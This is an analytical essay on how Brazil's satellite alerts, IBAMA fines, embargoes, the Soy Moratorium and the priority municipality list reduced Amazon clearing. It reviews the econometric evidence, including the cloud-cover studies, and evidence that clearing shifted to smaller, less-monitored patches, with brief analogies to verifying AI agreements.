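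The council's rule lets a bank clerk use a scientific survey to screen loan applicants without an officer's involvement, and a borrower has to prove any error in the survey. The rule applies only to people who want a loan, so it doesn't reach a speculator who clears public forest with his own money and hopes to sell the land.

The government also puts pressure on whole municipalities. Under a decree of December 2007, the environment ministry publishes a list of priority municipalities, chosen by the total area cleared, the area cleared in the last three years and whether the rate has been rising. Listed municipalities get more inspections and paperwork. Under the original rules, a municipality could leave the list only if landholders had registered 80% of its eligible land in the CAR and yearly clearing had fallen below 40 square kilometres. This gave mayors and law-abiding farmers a reason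 to press their neighbours to comply, because the listing hurt everyone's reputation.

IBAMA now also uses the list to decide where to impose remote embargoes. In slides, Rodrigo Agostinho, then head of the agency, mentioned a focus on 23 municipalities. More recently, the government has also offered funding. When Marina Silva left office as environment minister, she said that 70 of the 81 priority municipalities had joined an R$815 million programme that pays for things such as land regularisation, technical help for small farmers and inspection equipment.

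### Buyers as enforcers: the Soy Moratorium

For nearly twenty years soy farmers also faced a penalty from their customers. In 2006, under pressure from environmental groups and foreign buyers, the large trading companies agreed not to buy or finance soy from newly cleared Amazon land. The cut-off date was eventually set at July 2008. A working group compared satellite maps of soy fields with PRODES, and the traders refused farms that grew soy on land cleared after that date. The companies that signed bought about 90% of the region's soy, so a blocked farmer had few other places to sell.

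The Moratorium was stricter than the law. A farmer could legally clear the 20% of his property that the Forest Code allows, but the traders would still refuse his soy.

Before the pact, nearly a third of new soy fields directly replaced forest, and afterwards almost none did. Rausch, Reis and colleagues, in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, estimate that the pact cut deforestation in the areas at risk by 35% in its first decade, or about 1.8 million hectares. The area under soy still nearly tripled, because farmers could expand onto between 9.7 and 15 million hectares cleared before the cut-off, which made compliance fairly cheap.

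The 35% is harder to establish than the fall in direct conversion, because federal enforcement tightened in the same years and an estimate has to separate the two effects. Soy planted on old pasture can also push ranchers into the forest, and a count of soy fields would miss the clearing that results.

The Soy Moratorium broke down in a dispute over taxes. Mato Grosso, which grows about 29% of Brazil's soy, passed a law in 2024 withdrawing tax benefits from companies that joined agreements stricter than legal requirements. A Supreme Court justice suspended the law that December, then allowed its main provision to apply from 1 January 2026 (Fachin, 2025, *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*). Meanwhile CADE, the competition authority, called the Moratorium anticompetitive (de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, 2026, *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium*). In November 2025 the Supreme Court suspended all related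 cases nationwide (STF, 2025, *ADI 7774 TPI / MT*).

The traders' association, ABIOVE, withdrew from the Moratorium in January 2026. Mato Grosso's governor called this a victory and said that the Forest Code would now be the benchmark (Brasil de Fato, 2026). Companies could have stayed in individually and given up the tax breaks, but by July the Moratorium's website no longer listed any (Mongabay, 2026).

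On 12 August the Supreme Court ruled that both the pact and the state laws penalising it were constitutional (Sá Pessoa, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, 2026). Traders may still refuse soy from cleared land, but states may penalise them for doing so. Rausch and colleagues expect up to 1.4 million hectares of extra clearing over ten years.

AI companies that promise more than the law requires could face the same treatment. A government that wanted faster AI development could make such promises expensive instead of forbidding them.

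### What a penalty is worth

The area under embargo is the closest published measure of how often a clearing meets an official response. Of the 5,120 square kilometres that PRODES recorded as cleared in the Amazon biome in 2025, 500 had a permit and 763 were under embargo, according to IBAMA's annual report. Embargoes therefore covered about 17% of the clearing that had no permit, up from about 15% in 2024. These figures count area, not alerts, and a clearing can draw a fine without an embargo, so the share that met any response was probably somewhat higher. It would have to be several times higher for most of the clearing without a permit to have met one. Most of the land that IBAMA embargoed in 2025 was not part of that year's Amazon clearing.

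With identification and response merged into one chance of a case, the product of the links times the size of the penalty gives the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of a case × chance that the penalty takes effect × size of the penalty.

The numbers below are illustrative, but they are not far from the published ones.

| | Detection | Case | Penalty takes effect | Chance of paying |
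|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8% |
| Perfect detection | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Twice as many cases | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.6% |
| Penalties that usually stick | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 9% |

Raising the last link from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the starting chance by five, whereas perfect detection adds only 0.2 percentage points. If anything, 0.1 is too high for the Brazilian system. IBAMA once gave 4% as the ceiling for payments, and using that figure lowers the chance to 0.7%.

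With a 1.8% chance of having to pay, an offender fined R$5,000 per hectare faces an expected cost of R$90. If he pays only after ten years of appeals and could earn 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the present value of that cost is about R$35. Even with no delay, the fine would have to be more than R$55,000 per hectare for its expected cost to exceed a gain of R$1,000 from clearing the land.

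An embargo can deter more than a larger fine. Suppose it costs the landholder R$2,000 per hectare in lost credit and sales, and takes effect in eight cases out of ten. Its expected cost is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 2,000, or R$288 per hectare, about three times that of the fine. Burning a tractor is a strong deterrent for the same reason, since the owner bears the full loss that day.

The formula assumes that ranchers know these odds. In practice, they judge the risk by whether a neighbour lost a tractor or ignored a fine, and they may overestimate or underestimate it. Seizures can also reduce clearing without changing how ranchers see the risk, because a man whose tractor has been seized cannot clear the next plot with it. Assunção and colleagues consider both fear of being caught and loss of equipment as explanations, but cannot distinguish between them with their data.

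## How much enforcement reduced clearing

Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon peaked at more than 27,000 square kilometres in 2004, the year DETER began, and had fallen to about 6,500 by 2011. The timing suggests that alerts and inspections worked, although offenders pay so few of IBAMA's fines that the fines seem unlikely to have deterred them. Soy and beef prices also changed considerably in those years, and the government was creating protected areas and restricting farm credit. Economists therefore had to separate the effect of enforcement from the effects of everything else that changed.

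### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose municipality A loses 100 square kilometres of forest in a year and IBAMA issues 40 fines there, while municipality B loses 5 and gets 2 fines. Comparing the two would make it look as though fines cause deforestation. Following each municipality over time does not solve the problem, because a surge of clearing in A brings more alerts, more inspectors and more fines. If the inspectors then discourage some clearing, the two effects can cancel out in the data.

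They do cancel out in the Brazilian data. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) begins with an ordinary regression of clearing on fines. The estimated effect is 0.0002, with a standard error three times as large, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Researchers who study policing have the same difficulty, since police also go where the crime is. Some have looked for occasions when police numbers changed for reasons unrelated to crime, such as an election or a terrorist attack. The Amazon offered better evidence, because where inspectors went varied by chance across the whole region every year.

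### Clouds as a natural experiment

DETER issues no alert for ground hidden under cloud, so IBAMA is less likely to send officers there, even if people are clearing the forest. Cloud cover in a given year is largely a matter of chance, so a municipality with an unusually cloudy year should get fewer inspectors than usual for a reason unconnected with how much its residents wanted to clear. If clearing then rises, the likely cause is the drop in inspectors. Economists call a source of chance variation like this an instrumental variable.

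Assunção, Gandour and Rocha applied the idea to 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016. IBAMA publishes no record of where it deploys its officers, so they used the number of deforestation fines in each municipality and year as a proxy. Fines suit the purpose because officers issue one at nearly every illegal clearing they find, and it doesn't matter here whether anyone pays. The estimate has two stages:

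fines this year = β × cloud this year + controls

clearing next year = δ × fines this year, as predicted from cloud + controls

The second equation uses only the variation in fines caused by cloud cover. It relates that variation to clearing a year later because would-be offenders need time to notice that inspectors have become more or less common.

The controls account for other ways that cloud and clearing might be connected. Both equations include rain and temperature, which vary with cloud and can affect a farmer's decision to clear. They also include the area that PRODES, the source of the deforestation data, could not observe, because cloud can hide clearings from it. Each municipality has its own constant, which absorbs fixed features such as soil, and each year has one that absorbs shocks to the whole region. The equations also control for local crop and cattle prices.

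Cloud did keep inspectors away. In the first stage, a municipality that went from no cloud to complete cloud would have received 9.66 fewer fines, against an average of 10.5. A more ordinary increase of ten percentage points meant about one fine fewer. In the following year, the same ten points of extra cloud went with about 5% more clearing. One missing fine therefore corresponds to about 5% more clearing, and the exact calculation is a single division:

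δ = 0.4863 / (−9.6628) = −0.0503

The figure 0.4863 is the effect of cloud on the next year's clearing, measured on an inverse hyperbolic sine scale. This scale behaves like a logarithm for large values but can also handle zero, and small changes on it are roughly percentages. A fine here stands for a visit by officers and everything that came with it, including embargoes and burnt tractors.

The journal article estimates that increasing monitoring and enforcement by half cuts municipal deforestation by 25%. For the average municipality, that increase means about five extra fines, each of which reduces clearing by about 5%. Using the published standard error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to about 50%, so the data show fairly clearly that inspectors reduced clearing but leave the size of the reduction quite uncertain.

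### Could cloud work in some other way?

The estimate is valid only if clouds affect clearing solely through their effect on inspections. Nobody can prove this, but Assunção, Gandour and Rocha looked for evidence against it.

The first check was on timing. Cloud in one year did not predict fines in the year before, which it could not have affected. In monthly data, fines fell two months after the cloud, about as long as it might take to organise a visit and process the paperwork. Next year's cloud did not predict this year's clearing either, as it would have if people simply cleared more in cloudy places.

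The second check used the years before DETER. No inspector depended on its images until 2005, so cloud should not have affected clearing before then. Using NASA's cloud records, the economists found that cloud mostly had no effect on the next year's clearing from 2002 to 2004. The one exception was 2002, when more cloud meant less clearing. From 2006 on, more cloud consistently meant more clearing. This is the most persuasive test in the paper, because a direct effect of weather on farmers should have shown up before 2005 as well.

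The result also held when the sample and controls changed. The estimate per fine stayed between about −0.046 and −0.067 in tests that allowed for different trends in heavily cleared municipalities, dropped the half with the least forest, used other weather data, or added controls for protected areas and the priority list. It was significant only at the 8% level when the test allowed for errors shared by a whole state instead of a small group of neighbouring municipalities.

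The design cannot separate the effect of fear of punishment from that of losing equipment. It also cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of the officers, because cloud removes both at once. If banks or buyers also acted on DETER's alerts, the estimate includes their influence as well as IBAMA's. The study measures clearing with PRODES, so a landholder's switch to clearings too small for the official figures would count as a reduction.

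### One study, several headlines

Assunção, Gandour and Rocha revised this research for about a decade, so the numbers differ widely between versions. *DETERring Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, an early draft, covered 526 municipalities and only the years 2007 to 2011. Its main finding was that clearing was 75% lower than it would have been without any fines.

| Version | Years | Headline estimate | Clearing avoided per year by all enforcement |
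|---|---|---|---|
| Early draft | 2007–2011 | 75% less clearing than with no fines, and 60% less than without the policy change of 2004 | About 26,000 km² |
| 2019 working paper | 2006–2016 | Halving enforcement raises clearing by 44% | About 27,000 km² |
| 2023 journal article | 2006–2016 | Half as much enforcement again cuts clearing by 25% | About 27,000 km² |

The versions disagree less than the headlines suggest, since each headline answers a different question. The step from 44% to 25% deserves a closer look, though, because the period and the number of municipalities did not change. The 2019 working paper by Assunção and colleagues took its headline from a regression on the logarithm of clearing, in which each fine had a coefficient of −0.0743. Losing half the average number of fines then gives

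e^(0.0743 × 9.87 / 2) = 1.44,

or 44% more clearing. The journal article prints the same coefficient, but takes its headline from the inverse hyperbolic sine, where the coefficient is −0.0503. Put through the same formula, that gives a rise of about 28%.

The lower figure is the better one to quote. The higher figure comes from an estimate that uses the logarithm of the area cleared. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the economists first added 0.01 square kilometres to every municipality's figure. On that scale, a rise from zero to 0.1 square kilometres counts as much as a rise from 10 to 110, so the estimate gives great weight to tiny changes in places with almost no clearing. The journal article also corrects for neighbouring municipalities having the same cloud cover. With that correction, the logarithmic estimate narrowly misses the 5% threshold for statistical significance,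 while the lower estimate meets it.

The totals in the last column of the table need even more caution. To get them, the economists set fines in every municipality to zero and used their equation to predict how much forest would have been cleared. For 2007 to 2016, they predicted 338,000 square kilometres of clearing, against an actual 69,500. The predicted total averages almost 34,000 a year for a decade, well above the worst year of the early 2000s. In a second simulation, they kept fines at their level before DETER and predicted 279,000 square kilometres of clearing, roughly the 2004 peak every year for ten years.

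Something else would probably have slowed clearing even without inspections. The simulation extrapolates from the effect of losing one or two inspections to cloud cover to the effect of losing all of them. It also assumes that each fine saves the same share of a municipality's area, so a fine in Altamira, which is enormous, is counted as saving many times as much land as a fine in a small municipality.

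Assunção, Gandour and Rocha estimated that each tonne of avoided carbon dioxide cost $0.69. They divided the entire budgets of IBAMA and INPE for the period, $6.85 billion including the agencies' other work, by nearly 10 billion tonnes of avoided emissions. Even if the avoided clearing were ten times smaller, the cost would be about $7 a tonne, still below the $10 that many carbon-pricing schemes charged at the time.

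### A second look at the clouds

Picchetti (2026), in *Randomization Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects in Short Panels with Autoregressive Instruments*, went back to the same data and raised a new objection, that cloudy years tend to follow cloudy years. About a third of an unusual amount of cloud carries over to the next year. Cloud in 2010 is therefore partly a sign of cloud in 2009 and 2011, so an estimate meant for one year's inspections includes some of the effect of the inspections before and after it.

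Picchetti first repeated the original calculation and got the same coefficient, −0.050, but a weaker first stage. The F-statistic, which measures how strongly an instrument moves the variable it is supposed to move, was 8.1, compared with 10.1 in the original. Many economists worry when it is below 10. The estimate is a ratio, so a weak instrument can make it unreliable by leaving the denominator small and noisy.

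He then removed the predictable part of the cloud, leaving only the surprise in each year:

surprise this year = cloud this year − 0.33 × cloud last year

When this replaced raw cloud cover, the coefficient fell from −0.050 to −0.036. By the arithmetic above, 50% more enforcement would cut clearing by about 19% instead of 26%. The effect was still detectable two years after the fines, but not later. Landholders seem to respond to recent enforcement, so a government would have to keep sending inspectors.

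Picchetti tested whether the effect might be zero by shuffling the cloud surprises among municipalities within each year and counting how often the shuffled data produced a link as strong as the real one. If inspections had no effect, the real data should resemble the shuffled data. Using only the degrees of persistence that the cloud records support, he got a p-value of 0.014, so a link this strong would rarely arise by chance. The interval for the coefficient ran from −0.069 to −0.019.

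Two stricter versions did not rule out an effect of zero. The first takes the least favourable result over every possible degree of persistence, and its p-value was 0.35. This is very weak evidence against an effect, because the same test missed the effect every time when Picchetti simulated data with a real effect and a persistence of 0.5. The second uses state averages, and even the less demanding test then gave a p-value of 0.69. This result is harder to dismiss. It fits the weaker result that Assunção, Gandour and Rocha got when they allowed for errors shared across a state, and it suggests that a good part of the evidence comes from differences between large regions.

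The re-analysis supports the original finding that enforcement reduced clearing, but it estimates a smaller effect. A fair central guess is that a 50% change in enforcement changes clearing by 20 to 25%, with a wide margin on both sides.

### Neighbours and farms

Inspectors in one municipality could push clearing into the next. The 2019 working paper tested this by estimating how a municipality's fines related to clearing in its neighbourhood, defined in three ways: the municipalities that share a border, the three nearest ones, and all those with a centre within 100 kilometres. Under all three definitions, more fines went with less clearing in the neighbourhood too, whereas displacement would have led to more.

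People near an inspected municipality may have concluded that they could be next. DETER covered the whole Amazon, so moving a few dozen kilometres did not take anyone outside the monitored area. The test does not measure displacement to another region or to smaller clearings, and it does not appear in the journal article's main text.

If inspections also deter clearing in neighbouring municipalities, the main estimate is probably somewhat low. The method compares municipalities with more and fewer inspectors, and nearby inspectors would have reduced clearing in some of the municipalities with fewer. Picchetti's tests have the same weakness, since they assume that fines in one municipality do not affect clearing in another.

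In the working paper, the economists also looked for damage to farming and found none. Municipalities with more fines had, if anything, higher agricultural output the following year. They suggest that the presence of officers made the countryside more orderly, or that farmers got more out of land they had already cleared. But official statistics measure only formal production, so a family that had to leave an unregistered plot it lived off would not appear in them.

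### What happened to the listed municipalities

The priority list is a useful second test because DETER monitored listed and unlisted municipalities in the same way, but the response to clearing was stronger in the listed ones, with more inspections, stricter licensing and checks on land titles. *Optimal Environmental Targeting in the Amazon Rainforest* (Assunção, McMillan and colleagues, 2022) measured how the government's listing of the first 36 municipalities in January 2008 affected clearing in 2009 and 2010.

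The government never published its exact criteria, so the economists inferred them from the municipalities it had listed. They could reproduce the list with 98% accuracy by picking the municipalities that had lost more than 2,137 square kilometres of forest in total and more than 222 in the last three years. A rule this mechanical left little room for mayors to lobby their way off the list, which makes the results more credible.

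But it also meant that the listed municipalities were very different from the rest. The economists therefore used changes-in-changes, a variant of the usual difference-in-differences method that compares places at the same level of clearing. The usual method assumes that the listed group would otherwise have changed by the same amount as the unlisted group did on average, which is a poor assumption when one group clears far more than the other.

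Suppose, as an invented example, that a listed municipality cleared 1% of its remaining forest in 2007, a rate that would have put it at the 90th percentile of the unlisted group. Two years later, the 90th percentile of the unlisted group has dropped to 0.7%. The method takes 0.7% as what the listed municipality would have cleared without the list. If it actually cleared 0.4%, the list reduced clearing by 0.3 percentage points. The method repeats this calculation for the whole range of municipalities, after removing the influence of rain, prices and similar factors.

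By this method, the list cut clearing in the listed municipalities by 43%, or 3,050 square kilometres, over the two years. The average effect grew between 2009 and 2010, as expected if landholders took time to believe in the new regime. The method assumes that no other change affected only one group, a strong assumption in a period when several policies overlapped.

Clearing fell in neighbouring municipalities here too. The economists looked at unlisted municipalities that bordered a listed one and had come fairly near the thresholds themselves, where landholders had good reason to fear being listed next. Reduced clearing there saved another 1,102 square kilometres of forest, about a quarter of the total saved. When the economists calculated the best possible list, it was more scattered if they counted these effects on neighbours, because listing a solid block of municipalities leaves fewer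 unlisted neighbours to deter.

The list combined several measures, so the 43% can't be credited to inspectors alone, though there is some evidence that they accounted for most of it. In the cloud study, listed municipalities received nearly nine more fines a year than others in comparable conditions, and being on the list had no clear separate effect after controlling for fines.

*DETERring more than Deforestation* (Araujo and Possebom, 2025) estimates that the wider state presence that came with DETER also prevented about 1,477 homicides a year in the region, a 15% reduction. If the estimate is right, the reduction came from the officers whom the alerts brought to the area, since satellite images alone would not prevent murders.

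### Were prices the real cause?

The main rival explanation is that clearing fell because it became less profitable. Most cleared land becomes pasture or cropland, and before 2008 deforestation tended to rise and fall with beef and soy prices. Critics can therefore argue that enforcement began just as the market was turning, and that the market caused the decline.

Prices do not explain the cloud results well. A world price for soy affects every municipality that grows it, cloudy or not, and the constant for each year removes any change common to the whole region. Because some municipalities depend more on soy or cattle than others, the economists also built a local price index, which weighted the prices of cattle, soy, cassava, rice, corn and sugarcane by each product's importance in the municipality before the study began. They used prices from Paraná, a state in the far south, so that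 clearing in the Amazon could not have affected the index. To produce the cloud results despite these controls, prices would have to rise specifically in municipalities that had been unusually cloudy the year before.

The price explanation also fits the years after 2008 poorly. Assunção, McMillan and colleagues observe that the link between prices and clearing became much weaker then, and that clearing stayed down while international prices rose. This is only a pattern in a graph, but it is what one would expect if enforcement had begun to hold landholders back.

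It is harder to tell how much of the total fall each cause explains. The early draft of the cloud study cites an earlier estimate that conservation policies of the later 2000s avoided over 60,000 square kilometres of clearing, after allowing for prices. The same draft credits stricter monitoring and enforcement with avoiding 62,000 square kilometres between 2007 and 2011. If both figures were right, monitoring and enforcement would account for nearly the whole effect of policy, leaving almost nothing for other policies such as protected areas and credit restrictions. More likely, the larger estimates for monitoring include some of the effect of those other policies.

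High prices make clearing more profitable, so a government needs a higher expected penalty to hold clearing at the same level. When prices are low, strong enforcement may look more effective than it is, because low prices also reduce clearing.

### Alerts with fewer officers behind them

Most tropical countries that receive satellite alerts have much less enforcement capacity than Brazil, which could send a national environmental police force. Two studies from 2021 examine the effects of alerts in those countries.

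In *The impact of near-real-time deforestation alerts across the tropics*, Moffette, Alix-Garcia and colleagues tracked deforestation in 22 countries from 2011 to 2018, before and after GLAD alerts became available. Anyone can see these alerts for free on Global Forest Watch and subscribe to notices for a particular area. In African areas where people had subscribed, the probability of deforestation fell by 18% relative to its earlier average. The economists found no such effect in South America or Asia.

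Organisations chose whether to subscribe, so part of the African effect could reflect the kind of organisation that signs up. A park authority that asks for alerts probably already intends to protect its forest. If so, the alerts would still help people who are ready to act. The missing effect in South America is also ambiguous, because Brazil already had DETER and a second stream of alerts may have added little.

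Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen ran a randomised trial in 76 Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon, described in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling*. They assigned some of the communities to a monitoring programme that gave local people training, satellite alerts and pay for patrolling the forest. When patrollers found a clearing, they reported it to the community, which could deal with the people responsible itself or go to the authorities.

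A lottery decided which communities received the programme, so they did not differ systematically from the others, and the comparison does not have to rely on cloud cover as the Brazilian estimates did. In the first year, communities in the programme lost on average 8.4 hectares less forest than the comparison group, a reduction of 52%. In the second year the difference fell to 3.3 hectares, or 21%, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The reductions were largest where the threat to the forest was greatest.

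The effect may have faded because enthusiasm wore off, or because people who wanted to clear forest learned how little would happen to them. With only 76 communities, the fading could also be noise. Every community that received alerts also received the training and the pay, so the trial can't show how much the satellites contributed. It does show that a community can use alerts to protect its forest without a police force, at least for a year.

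### Alerts with and without a response

No study here measures the effect of alerts that nobody acts on. In Brazil, when clouds blocked alerts, officers weren't sent either. In Peru, alerts came with paid patrols, and in the 22-country study they went to subscribers who had asked for them. The priority list comes closest to testing response separately, because satellites watched every municipality but the government tightened enforcement in only some, and clearing fell most in those. GLAD subscriptions had no apparent effect outside Africa, which also suggests that response matters, though less clearly. The evidence for alerts plus a response is fairly good, but these studies give no reason to expect much from alerts alone.

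In Brazil, a 50% increase in enforcement seems to have cut clearing by roughly a fifth to a quarter, even though offenders rarely paid their fines. But that is an average over thousands of landholders, most of whom had modest sums at stake. A limit on AI training would apply to a handful of companies or states with a great deal to gain, and there is no reason to assume they would respond like ranchers. Cutting violations by a quarter would also be a poor result if each violation were serious.

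The parties to an AI agreement could make their system easier to evaluate than Brazil's by choosing some inspection sites by lottery, as the researchers in Peru did with communities. They could then compare the sites drawn with those not drawn to learn whether visits changed anything. If they sent inspectors only to suspicious sites, visits and violations would rise and fall together, which would hide the effect of the visits. Even with a lottery, they would need many sites and many years. The estimate for Brazil, based on 521 municipalities and a decade of data, still ranged from 2% to 50%.

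## How clearing adapted to the monitoring

The main Brazilian studies that credit enforcement with the fall in clearing all measure clearing with PRODES, whose official rate excludes areas such as small patches, regrowth and degraded forest. If landholders moved their clearing into these areas, the studies would have counted it as forest saved. Economists call it displacement when an activity shifts to a place, form or size that the authorities do not monitor or do not enforce against.

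### Smaller clearings

Patches smaller than 25 hectares made up a quarter of all clearing in the Brazilian Amazon in 2004 and more than half by 2012. Pashley, in *Hard-to-detect small-scale clearance of Amazon rainforest*, took these figures from a study by the Climate Policy Initiative and the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro. DETER could not detect clearings that small in those years, and the study linked the shift to the monitoring, according to Mongabay (2015).

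The percentages make the shift look more like evasion than it was. Total clearing fell from about 27,000 square kilometres to about 5,000 over the same years, while the share in small patches rose from a quarter to half. The area cleared in small patches therefore fell from about 6,750 square kilometres to 2,500, or by roughly 60%, and the area cleared in larger patches fell by almost 90%. Small clearings could have gained that share without any rancher switching from large to small.

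Government policy explains much of the change in clearing size. IBAMA concentrated at first on clearings above 100 hectares, and Leal Filho et al. report that their share of the total fell from 44% in 2004 to 17% in 2012. When enforcement weakened, the share rose again, reaching 47% in 2022. This reversal is better evidence of the policy's effect than the original decline. If the share had fallen because ranchers had run out of large tracts, or because small farmers had taken over the frontier, it would not have risen again.

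Kalamandeen, Gloor and colleagues (2018), in *Pervasive Rise of Small-scale Deforestation in Amazonia*, counted clearings across all nine Amazon countries. They used Global Forest Change (GFC), a University of Maryland map that records tree loss in each 30-metre Landsat pixel, and compared annual averages for 2001–2007 and 2008–2014.

| Size of clearing | Per year, 2001–2007 | Per year, 2008–2014 | Change |
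|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 ha | 2,069,303 | 2,709,837 | +31% |
| 1–6.25 ha | 445,736 | 457,348 | +3% |
| 6.25–50 ha | 110,007 | 82,481 | −25% |
| 50–100 ha | 6,965 | 3,487 | −50% |
| 100–500 ha | 4,258 | 1,712 | −60% |
| Over 500 ha | 482 | 141 | −71% |

The fall in large clearings is statistically significant, but the rise in the smallest ones is not (p = 0.16, with only seven years of data on each side of the comparison).

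The table also fits poorly with the idea that landholders were trying to stay under the PRODES limit. A rancher who wanted to stay out of the official rate would clear five or six hectares at a time, but the number of clearings between 1 and 6.25 hectares hardly changed. The growth was in patches under one hectare, much smaller than they needed to be to stay under the limit. Clearings also shrank in Bolivia, where monitoring and penalties were weaker than in Brazil. Kalamandeen and colleagues think that some large Brazilian owners may have been avoiding detection, but they warn against inferring causes from patch sizes. Fire damage, for instance, can show up in GFC as scattered small clearings.

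Whatever the motive, the official rate missed a growing share of forest loss. Within the forest that PRODES covers, patches below 6.25 hectares, which the official rate excludes, made up about 23% of the loss recorded in GFC in 2004 and about 53% in 2013.

### The gap that opened after 2008

The best-known case for displacement is the 2016 study by Richards and colleagues. They asked whether PRODES was still a good measure of deforestation once landholders could be punished for appearing in it. The government had used PRODES mainly for measurement until 2008, when it began to base credit restrictions and penalties on it.

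Researchers compared PRODES with two satellite records that were not used to impose penalties, GFC and FIRMS, a NASA record of active fires. From 2002 to 2008, PRODES showed an average loss of about 19,000 square kilometres a year and GFC about 20,000, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). From 2009 to 2013, the PRODES average fell to about 5,000 and the GFC average to about 10,000, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). FIRMS peaked in the same years as GFC, 2010 and 2012.

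Overall, PRODES recorded only 51% of the loss in GFC. The loss it left out each year included 5,000 to 6,000 square kilometres in plots below 6.25 hectares, about 2,500 on land that PRODES had already marked as deforested, and about 500 in drier forest that it classed as non-forest.

To estimate how much clearing had escaped, they divided the region into 4,931 squares, each 30 kilometres on a side, and used the difference-in-differences method:

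missed clearing = (GFC after − GFC before) − (PRODES after − PRODES before)

The calculation assumes that the two records would have kept moving together without the new penalties. With the rounded regional averages, it gives (10,000 − 20,000) − (5,000 − 19,000), or 4,000 square kilometres a year and 20,000 over five years. The published figure is the more cautious total from the regression on the grid squares, nearly 9,000 square kilometres, which is about the area of Puerto Rico.

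The gap was widest in northern Mato Grosso, where soy farmers wanted land, and in north-eastern Pará, where companies were investing in cattle processing, soy and palm oil. To register in the CAR, many large owners in both states had hired mapping specialists, who had to know how the government classified each piece of forest. Richards and colleagues argue that these landholders had the strongest reason to keep clearing and the best idea of where they could do it unnoticed. Small farmers had less technical help and less need of it, because inspectors were less likely to visit them.

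This geographical argument is suggestive, but it doesn't show intent. Long-settled farming regions also have more regrowth, forest fragments and planted trees, which widen the gap between the two maps even if nobody is hiding any clearing.

### Displacement or a limit to enforcement's reach

A simpler reading of the same figures is that enforcement may have reduced clearing where PRODES could record it and had no effect elsewhere. In an invented example, a region loses 100 hectares of monitored forest and 20 of unmonitored forest a year, and enforcement then cuts the monitored loss to 50. If the unmonitored loss stays at 20, enforcement has saved 50 hectares a year. If it rises to 30 because some people moved, enforcement has saved only 40. PRODES records a fall of 50 and diverges from a map of all tree loss in both cases, so only a rise in unmonitored loss is evidence of displacement.

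Richards and colleagues report that clearing in the drier and riverside forests stayed steady throughout the period they studied, which fits the simpler reading. Co-author Leah VanWey made a stronger claim in Brown University's announcement of the study, *Significant deforestation in Brazilian Amazon goes undetected, study finds* (2016), where she said that clearing had expanded in the areas outside PRODES. The paper does not support that claim for the drier and riverside forests.

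Even if all 9,000 square kilometres were displacement, most of the decline would remain. PRODES recorded about 14,000 square kilometres less clearing per year in 2009–2013 than in 2002–2008, or 70,000 over the five years, so the 9,000 is about 13% of the fall. If enforcement caused only half of the fall, the 9,000 is about a quarter of the reduction due to enforcement. The cloud-based estimate of the effect of inspections could be too high by a similar proportion, and its design provides no way to detect that. VanWey herself called enforcement through PRODES "incredibly effective in protecting primary forest".

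### The replies

The same journal, *Conservation Letters*, published two replies in 2017. In *Are Brazil deforesters avoiding detection?*, Bustamante, Valeriano and colleagues (2017), a group that included INPE staff, called the analysis biased and not very robust. The INPE staff had an interest in defending their series, but they also knew better than anyone how it was made.

Differences in definition are a serious problem for any such comparison. The Maryland data cover any loss of trees taller than five metres, in patches as small as 0.09 hectares, whether people or nature caused it, and include harvests in timber plantations. Global Forest Watch (2026), which publishes the data, explains the differences. Such disagreement is normal. Eight leading forest maps agreed on where forests are only 26% of the time, according to Spatial Source's *Global forest maps could be out by a factor 10*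 (2026).

A constant difference in definition can't explain why the gap opened, because it cancels out in a before-and-after comparison. For the critics to be right, the difference must have grown, which could have happened for two reasons. First, GFC's producers changed their method for the years from 2011, though Kalamandeen and colleagues found much the same patterns in an older version without the change. Second, the PRODES mask is permanent. *Increasing fragmentation of forest cover in Brazil's Legal Amazon* points out that the forest inside the survey can therefore only shrink, while people also clear the regrowth that the mask hides. PRODES would then include a falling share of all tree clearing even if landholders weren't responding to the monitoring.

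Kalamandeen and colleagues removed the effect of the mask by counting GFC loss only in the forest that PRODES covers. GFC was then about 34% below PRODES in 2001–2003 and about 72% above it in 2012–2014. The gap remains after this correction, which supports Richards and colleagues. But it widened gradually from the start, which makes it harder to attribute to the 2008 policy change.

Rajão, Moutinho and Soares (2017), in *The Rights and Wrongs of Brazil's Forest Monitoring Systems*, objected that the study ignored the government's other systems: DETEX for selective logging, DEGRAD for degradation, and TerraClass for regrowth and land use. They added that, contrary to what the study implied, Brazil does not base its emissions accounts on PRODES clearing alone. These points answer the charge that Brazil was unaware of the other losses, but not the argument about incentives, because credit restrictions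 and embargoes depended on PRODES and not on TerraClass.

In their 2017 rejoinder, *Enforcement Evasion Highlights Need for Better Satellite‐Based Forest Governance*, Richards, Cohn and colleagues repeated that PRODES was capturing a declining share of deforestation. Evidence on patch sizes, published the following year by a team including INPE researchers, supports this claim. There is much weaker support for their explanation that landholders chose what to clear with PRODES in mind.

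Official data can miss a large share of clearing even when nobody is evading the monitoring. Over 17 years, people in one reserve in Amapá, in the far north, cleared 3.7 times the area recorded in the official data, according to *Spatial and Temporal Patterns of Deforestation in Rio Cajarí Extrative Reserve*. Few people live there, and they make small, scattered clearings, partly in savanna. PRODES works well on the big farming frontiers but poorly in places like this.

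### A gang that hired mapping specialists

At least one case of deliberate evasion is well documented. In February 2014, more than thirty Kayapó people went to the Brasília office of IBAMA's director of environmental protection to report land grabbers in Pará. *O grileiro dos jardins*, an investigation by the Brazilian environmental news site O Eco, describes the operation they exposed. The son of a wealthy São Paulo cattle rancher allegedly ran it, and it employed mapping professionals to deceive the monitoring satellites.

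The specialists spread the clearing over many separate points, which investigators called "multi-point" deforestation, according to IHU (2016), the news site of a Brazilian university institute. The group also used front men, who took title to the stolen land with forged documents and, when inspectors came, confessed to environmental crimes to protect the people behind them. IBAMA's agents mapped the clearings with Indigenous people, according to the British investigative group Earthsight, and in June 2016 police arrested several alleged collaborators.

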